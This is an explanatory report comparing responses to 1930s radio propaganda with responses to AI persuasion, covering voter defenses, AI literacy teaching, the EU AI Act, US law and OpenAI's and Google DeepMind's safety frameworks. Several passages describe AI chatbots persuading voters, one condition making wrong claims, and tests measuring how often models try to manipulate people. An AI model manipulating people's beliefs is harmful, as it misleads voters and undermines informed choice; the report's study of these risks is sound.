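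Asking who controls the chatbot and what they want takes seconds and works on claims that nobody has checked. It is also the defense against persuasive AI with the best evidence behind it. Two separate teams found that it roughly halved the effect. But it makes people discount the chatbot's true claims along with its false ones. Voters also need a way to find the answers, and a campaign may hide the instructions it gave the chatbot, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures that authorities can enforce and audit. The 1951 experiment with *Pravda* and Oppenheimer also suggests that people may stop discounting a distrusted source within a month.

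A second AI could check every claim almost immediately. Guo and colleagues also found that a lesson on manipulation techniques can help an AI. Their briefing widened the gap between one model's ratings of true and false claims from 0.77 points to 2.06, far more than it did for people, even though the claims concerned events after the model's training. A different model, however, apparently made the same mistake as pupils when given only the list of techniques. It did worse than before because it rated true claims lower, until the researchers added the reminder that the use of persuasion does not prove a claim false.

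Whoever controls the second AI could slant its answers too, so the voter should at least choose one from a different company. Guo and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by DeVerna and colleagues in which fact-checks from a language model could make people worse at judging headlines. The best combination for this voter looks like asking who runs the chatbot and then checking its most important claim elsewhere, though nobody seems to have compared all four strategies in conversation with a persuasive AI.

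### AI literacy in schools and boyd's warning

Education authorities are starting to treat AI as part of media literacy. In 2025 the European Commission and the OECD, which runs the PISA tests of fifteen-year-olds, published a draft framework for AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. PISA is due to assess media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029. Like Arno Jewett's experiment in Minnesota, it will test pupils who know they should be on their guard.

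A small survey suggests that such a test could miss what students do once they suspect something is false. For *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Keyrouz (2026) questioned 36 students in Lebanon, all of whom had recently seen something online that they suspected was false or made by AI. Ignoring it was a usual response for 64 per cent, and reporting it for only 17 per cent. Some knew how to check a post but doubted that reporting it would do any good. Keyrouz recommends teaching students how platforms choose what to show them, a version of asking who controls the system, and argues that students should not be solely responsible for dealing with false content.

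The technology researcher danah boyd made a more basic objection in 2017 and 2018. American schools had taught young people to question what they read and do their own research. Because many Americans already distrusted journalists and scientists, boyd argued, these lessons could lead students to trust only themselves and their own search results. Propagandists could exploit this habit of questioning, and the Russian state broadcaster RT used the slogan "Question More". Media literacy educators replied that boyd was describing crude lessons, and that good teaching also covers how to decide what deserves trust and how to examine one's own beliefs. Violet Edwards had said much the same for the Institute in 1938.

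Results are mixed on whether lessons against manipulation make people more suspicious in general. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of ways to fight health misinformation, cites research by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation could make people suspicious of all information, true or false. Bruns and colleagues, who favour teaching persuasion techniques, warn of the same danger. But Simchon and colleagues found no general rise in suspicion, and belief in true claims held steady in Guo's trial. These studies mostly tested short lessons, whereas boyd was describing a habit that people acquire over years of schooling. A trial of a 19-second video cannot test for that. Teachers can at least watch for it by including true statements in every exercise and taking off marks when pupils reject them.

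## How fast the responses came and how long they lasted

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis opened almost seventeen years after KDKA's first broadcast. PISA's first assessment of media and AI literacy, due in 2029, will come more than six years after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Educators seem to be reacting faster this time, but how much faster depends on the starting dates, because hardly anyone owned a radio in 1920, whereas most people with an internet connection could try ChatGPT on the day it came out.

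A fairer starting date for radio may be the year when half of American homes had a set. Just over 40 per cent had one in 1930 and 82.8 per cent in 1940, so a steady rise would have passed half in 1932. Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) gives 17 million sets for 1932, when there were roughly 30 million homes, so the true date was probably a little earlier. (Its figure for 1922, 6,000 sets, is a tenth of Caldwell's count of homes with sets and may be missing a zero.) The table therefore uses 1931 and subtracts calendar years to get each interval.

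| Response | Year | Years since 1920 | Years since half of homes had a set | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Act and the public interest standard | 1927 | 7 | 4 before | 99 years so far |
| League of Nations treaty | 1936 | 16 | 5 | Still in force on paper |
| Institute for Propaganda Analysis | 1937 | 17 | 6 | Just over 4 years of bulletins |
| Broadcasters' ban on selling time for controversy | 1939 | 19 | 8 | 6 years |
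| *The Invasion from Mars* | 1940 | 20 | 9 | Its picture of a panic stood for decades |
| *The People's Choice* | 1944 | 24 | 13 | Limited effects led the field for about 30 years |
| Army film experiments published | 1949 | 29 | 18 | Researchers still use much the same design |
| Fairness Doctrine | 1949 | 29 | 18 | 38 years |

Congress acted early, but its aim was to stop radio signals from interfering with one another. Apart from the commissioners' rulings on particular stations, the American responses aimed at persuasion came at least six years after half of American homes had a radio. How long a response lasted is a poor guide to how much good it did. The treaty is still in force but has hardly ever mattered. The broadcasters' ban on selling airtime for controversial subjects helped to remove Coughlin from the air, though they dropped it in 1945 after the FCC objected to that kind of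 policy at a station in Columbus, Ohio.

### The law on AI persuasion

The main binding rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission lists "harmful AI-based manipulation and deception" among nine banned practices, and this ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Under Article 5, the ban covers a technique only if it is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The technique must also seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

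Those conditions are hard to meet. A chatbot that argued politely for a candidate might well be legal even if 30 per cent of its claims were wrong, as they were in the most persuasive condition of the British experiments. Its errors might be accidental, and a court might not regard a changed vote as significant harm.

The Act's disclosure duties, including the duty to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, began on 2 August 2026. It had been reasonable to expect a delay, because the EU was rewriting the timetable for other parts of the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made those changes, appeared only nine days before the disclosure duties began. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the substance of the disclosure duties alone, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, only companies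 whose systems were already on the market got an extension, which gave them more time to mark the content those systems generate. That extension ended on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* runs to August 2028.

American law is patchier. In January 2024 some New Hampshire voters got calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Within three weeks the FCC ruled that AI voices counted as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers needed consent. The agency could move this fast because it only had to interpret an existing statute. No federal law requires campaigns to label AI in their advertisements.

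California had gone further before ChatGPT existed. A law that took effect there in July 2019 banned using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. In September 2024 the governor signed a wider ban on deceptive AI content about elections, but fifteen days later, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of it because it probably violated the First Amendment. Shuler lost a similar First Amendment argument in 1932 partly because radio frequencies were scarce, a reason that doesn't apply to the internet. Another California law, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI if they might otherwise be misled.

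### OpenAI's policy and Google DeepMind's

AI companies also write their own rules. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which The Decoder dates to late 2023, was a plan for monitoring new models for dangerous abilities. It tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. Models could score from "low" to "critical", and a "critical" score for persuasion meant a model could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

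OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the risks the company tracked on 15 April 2025. After that, OpenAI tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion.

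Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society had to deal with much of the problem but thought this did not excuse OpenAI. He put the company's argument to its own model, o3. The reply described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended studying persuasion at least as a research category.

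OpenAI had a reasonable case that tests before release can't catch an influence operation, which depends on who uses a model and how. The last of its five conditions, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, is harder to defend. Coughlin's broadcasts worked over years, so their harm probably wouldn't have counted as instantaneous. It might not have counted as irremediable either, since the gap in voting between places with strong and weak reception eventually closed, though only in 1972.

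In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangerous abilities it watches for. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and could reasonably cause severe harm by doing so. To test for this, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigns people to use no AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. It measures their attitudes beforehand, and their attitudes and behaviour afterwards. It also measures how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds.

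The company still calls the threshold exploratory. It also argues against very costly security for such models, partly because the harm would come slowly and "social defenses" could work against large-scale misuse. It is therefore relying on society to adapt, although trials of lessons and labels have had mixed results. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter Frontier Risk criticises the framework for depending on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

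In May 2026, OpenAI again listed manipulation among the risks it covers, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to meet European and Californian law. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells providers to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's framework covers the same four, so the law seems to have brought manipulation back. But the framework sets levels of danger only for the other three and doesn't say how much persuasive power would be too much. For manipulation, it says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

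| Response | Date | Full months since ChatGPT | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tracks persuasion | Late 2023 | About 12 | Dropped after about 16 months |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | February 2024 | 14 | Covers phone calls only |
| California's ban on deceptive election content | September 2024 | 21 | Mostly blocked after 15 days |
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | February 2025 | 26 | In force for 22 months |
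| Google DeepMind adds manipulation | September 2025 | 33 | Kept in April 2026, still exploratory |
| California's companion chatbot law | January 2026 | 37 | Requires disclosure in some cases |
| OpenAI lists manipulation again | May 2026 | 41 | No danger levels set |
| EU disclosure duties | August 2026 | 44 | In force for 4 months |

### Where to start the clock

The AI responses look very quick if we count from the first broadcast for radio and from ChatGPT's release for AI. The EU's ban applied after 26 months, while Congress took more than six years to pass the Radio Act and the commissioners took almost ten to act against Brinkley.

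But the European Commission had proposed the Act, including a ban on manipulation, in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The ban began to apply almost four years after it was proposed. The EU was quick partly because it had started before most people saw a need for regulation.

It is hard to find a date for AI that matches the year when half of homes had a radio. Half the population of rich countries had access to chatbots immediately, because most people already had a phone or a computer. Counting only regular use gives a much later date, and the EU's ban may have come before it, just as the Radio Act came four years before half of homes had a set.

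The response to radio looks fast when measured from a visible harm. Broadcasters adopted their code less than eight months after Coughlin's speech of November 1938, and he was off the air within two years. AI has no equivalent starting date, since nobody has shown that chatbots changed the result of an election. The European rules are mostly a precaution, whereas the broadcasters' code was a reaction to Coughlin.

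AI also changes faster than radio did. A family that bought a radio in 1930 could still hear Coughlin on it in 1939. In May 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) described the leading language models as about as persuasive as people. Two years later AI was beating champion debaters, and the EU's disclosure duties had still not taken effect. The responses to AI have therefore been slower, relative to the technology's progress, than they appear when counted in months.

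### Research that starts again

Orben explains why research tends to arrive late. In her account, people become alarmed about a new technology, particularly its effect on children. Politicians win attention by sharing the alarm, then leave scientists to find answers. The scientists have no general theory to connect the new technology with older ones, so they start almost from nothing. By the time they have useful results, the technology is too much a part of daily life to change easily, or the public is worrying about a newer one instead.

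She thinks the first researchers to study each medium treat it as a single thing that affects everybody in the same way. In 1941, for example, the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded from a study of hundreds of children that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared many of them to alcoholics. Later researchers ask which children are affected, and by what sort of programme. When a new medium appears, researchers start again by asking how it affects children in general.

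Research on radio's power to persuade came late. *The People's Choice* came out four years after Coughlin left the air, and the best estimates of his effect and that of Nazi radio came about eighty years after the broadcasts. Those estimates suggest that people who feared Coughlin in 1936 were at least partly right, even though they had poor evidence, so "panic" may be the wrong word for their reaction.

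Orben's account fits AI persuasion less well. British researchers began their largest experiment two years after ChatGPT's release, using a design close to Hovland's from 1945, and the trials of inoculation built on McGuire's work from the 1960s. These studies also follow much of Orben's advice. They examine a particular use of a technology, specify the people and period studied, and report the size of the effect. She also asks researchers to consider the direction of causation, which random assignment largely settles.

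Even so, some results have come too late to be much use. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's evidence that a plain AI label does not reduce persuasion came out just as the EU's disclosure rules took effect, years after lawmakers had settled their wording.

Orben proposes making policy before the evidence is complete, then monitoring the results and correcting mistakes. One version is a "science court", in which experts and affected groups would recommend a policy without waiting for scientific consensus. The EU's 2026 amendments to its AI Act show that lawmakers can revise AI rules little more than two years after passing them, though the main aim was to simplify the Act. Revising rules in response to new evidence would require researchers whose job is to test each rule once it applies.

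### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues focus more on what societies can do once a technology has spread than on why they react late. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI, taking as given which abilities exist and who has them. They expect the alternative, changing the models or restricting access to them, to become harder as more people can afford to build one. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020, and within two years another company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that.

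They divide adaptation into three kinds according to where it interrupts the harm, and apply them to election manipulation:

- *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or riskier. Governments can make election interference a crime, and social media companies can require proof that an account belongs to a person.
- *Defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for instance through public awareness campaigns and tools that show where a picture came from.
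- *Remedy* limits the damage after voters have already been misled. Governments can investigate openly and, in extreme cases, hold the election again.

They offer these as examples and do not judge how well each would work.

Most radio-age responses were avoidance or defence. Stations practised avoidance when they refused Coughlin airtime, and the Institute's lessons were a defence. Remedies were rarer. WMCA's announcer corrected Coughlin straight after his speech, and the 1936 treaty required governments to correct false broadcasts, but people who heard a speech often missed the correction.

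Bernardi and colleagues also describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out, measures the result and starts again. Americans in the 1930s mostly skipped the measurement. Nobody checked what listeners had gained from the decision against Brinkley or from the code. Osborn did measure the effect of lessons, but the Institute went on recommending them, so the cycle did not start again.

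A later proposal, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), would measure how well a society could cope with AI before a shock arrives. It first defines the outcome that matters and the capacities likely to affect it, then designs measurements for them. The Institute, which Filene had promised three years of funding, has a history that suggests measuring how long a protective programme's funding is guaranteed.

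### What kept a response alive

Legal standing made the most obvious difference to how long the responses lasted. The statutory equal-opportunities rule for candidates has lasted 99 years, while the Fairness Doctrine, which was only FCC policy, lasted 38. OpenAI's first policy on persuasion lasted about 16 months, and the company needed nobody's permission to end it. Changing the AI Act, by contrast, required the European Parliament and the member states to agree on a new regulation.

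Radio licensing lasted longer than the other responses partly because it suited a powerful industry. Schulman describes an alliance between Hoover, who relied on radio engineers and other experts, and large companies such as RCA that wanted protection from censorship, public supervision and smaller competitors. Licensing gave the networks the best channels, so they had good reason to defend it. AI companies could likewise come to support disclosure rules, since a plain label is a small burden and, on the evidence so far, doesn't make their products less persuasive.

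Money mattered most for teaching and research. The Institute depended on a few donors and on subscribers who could cancel at any time, while the Army, foundations and businesses backed persuasion research. In *Exploring Propaganda Scholarship in the 1930s and Today* (Schiffrin, 2024), the media scholar Victor Pickard argues that industry and foundation money went to less critical scholarship while anti-communists were pushing people like Miller out.

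The Institute also lacked political protection. Both left and right criticised it, and no powerful group stood to lose anything if it closed. By contrast, licensing, the code and wartime persuasion research each had the backing of a government or an industry.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits since 2023

Americans who study disinformation have recently had similar trouble. Schiffrin, in *Scholars Convene to Reconsider Columbia University’s Legacy of Media Literacy Teaching*, reports that Republicans in Congress subpoenaed researchers and issued a report in 2023 on the "weaponization of disinformation". Conservative groups sued, some researchers faced online harassment, and universities had to hire lawyers to defend their staff. Cuts in funding put work at Stanford and Harvard at risk. (Her two accounts of the conference name Marshall Field as the Institute's funder. The letters show that it was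 Edward Filene.)

Members of Congress suspected both the Institute and the recent projects of taking a political side while claiming to study propaganda. But the House committee did not call the Institute a communist front until 1947, five years after the bulletin had stopped, so that label can't explain why the Institute closed, though the committee's earlier inquiry may have contributed. The pressure since 2023 has fallen on projects that were still running, and lawyers are expensive even for a university that wins. The Institute had so little money that one serious lawsuit might have forced it to close.

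The complaints also differed. Many Republicans believed that researchers had helped officials and social media companies suppress conservative opinions. The Institute could not remove anybody's speech, though its choice of targets gave critics some reason to call it partisan. A programme that only teaches people to judge messages should be easier to defend than one that reports posts for removal, but Miller's experience suggests it won't be entirely safe from attack.

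Bauer argued at the 2024 conference that scholars should be open about their politics instead of claiming neutrality as Miller had. That would be more honest, but it could make public funding harder to keep when the other party wins an election. Spreading the work across institutions and countries may protect it better. The Institute was a single office in New York, whereas disinformation researchers work at many universities. British researchers have also run the largest experiments on AI persuasion, and Congress has much less influence over them.

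### Arguing from one case

The radio record is weak evidence for any rule about how long adaptation takes. The same war affected most of the entries in the first table, so they are not fully independent. It divided the Institute's supporters, gave stations a reason to drop Coughlin, made the treaty useless and led to funding for Hovland's experiments. Without the war, the Institute might have lasted twenty years, or it might still have run out of money in 1943.

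The laws also had other purposes. The seven years in the table before the Radio Act measure how long Congress took to deal with radio interference, not propaganda, and most of the AI Act deals with matters such as the safety of high-risk systems. The two dates are therefore much better evidence of how quickly legislators dealt with a new technology than of how quickly they dealt with persuasion.

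The most serious difference between radio and AI may be that radio changed slowly. A teacher could still use a 1937 lesson on Coughlin in 1939, because he was still one man making speeches and radio worked in much the same way. Google DeepMind published four versions of its safety framework between May 2024 and April 2026, and the models changed faster than that. A lesson about how a chatbot sounds, or a test that one model passes, could be out of date within a year. Asking who controls the system and what they want should stay useful longer, because it does not depend on how the model works.

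Some conclusions depend less on how typical radio was, because they explain only how particular responses ended. Letters and accounts show that the Institute lost money and supporters, and the FCC could end the Fairness Doctrine because Congress had left it out of the statute. One well-documented case can support explanations like these, but it can't show how often other protective institutions end the same way.

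The lesson also depends on the choice of radio as the example. Orben describes how the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency in 1954 and helped bring about restrictive laws. Critics have since attacked his research methods, and young people's aggression remained a problem after the laws passed. Someone who started with comic books instead of Coughlin would probably worry less about acting too late and more about acting on bad evidence.
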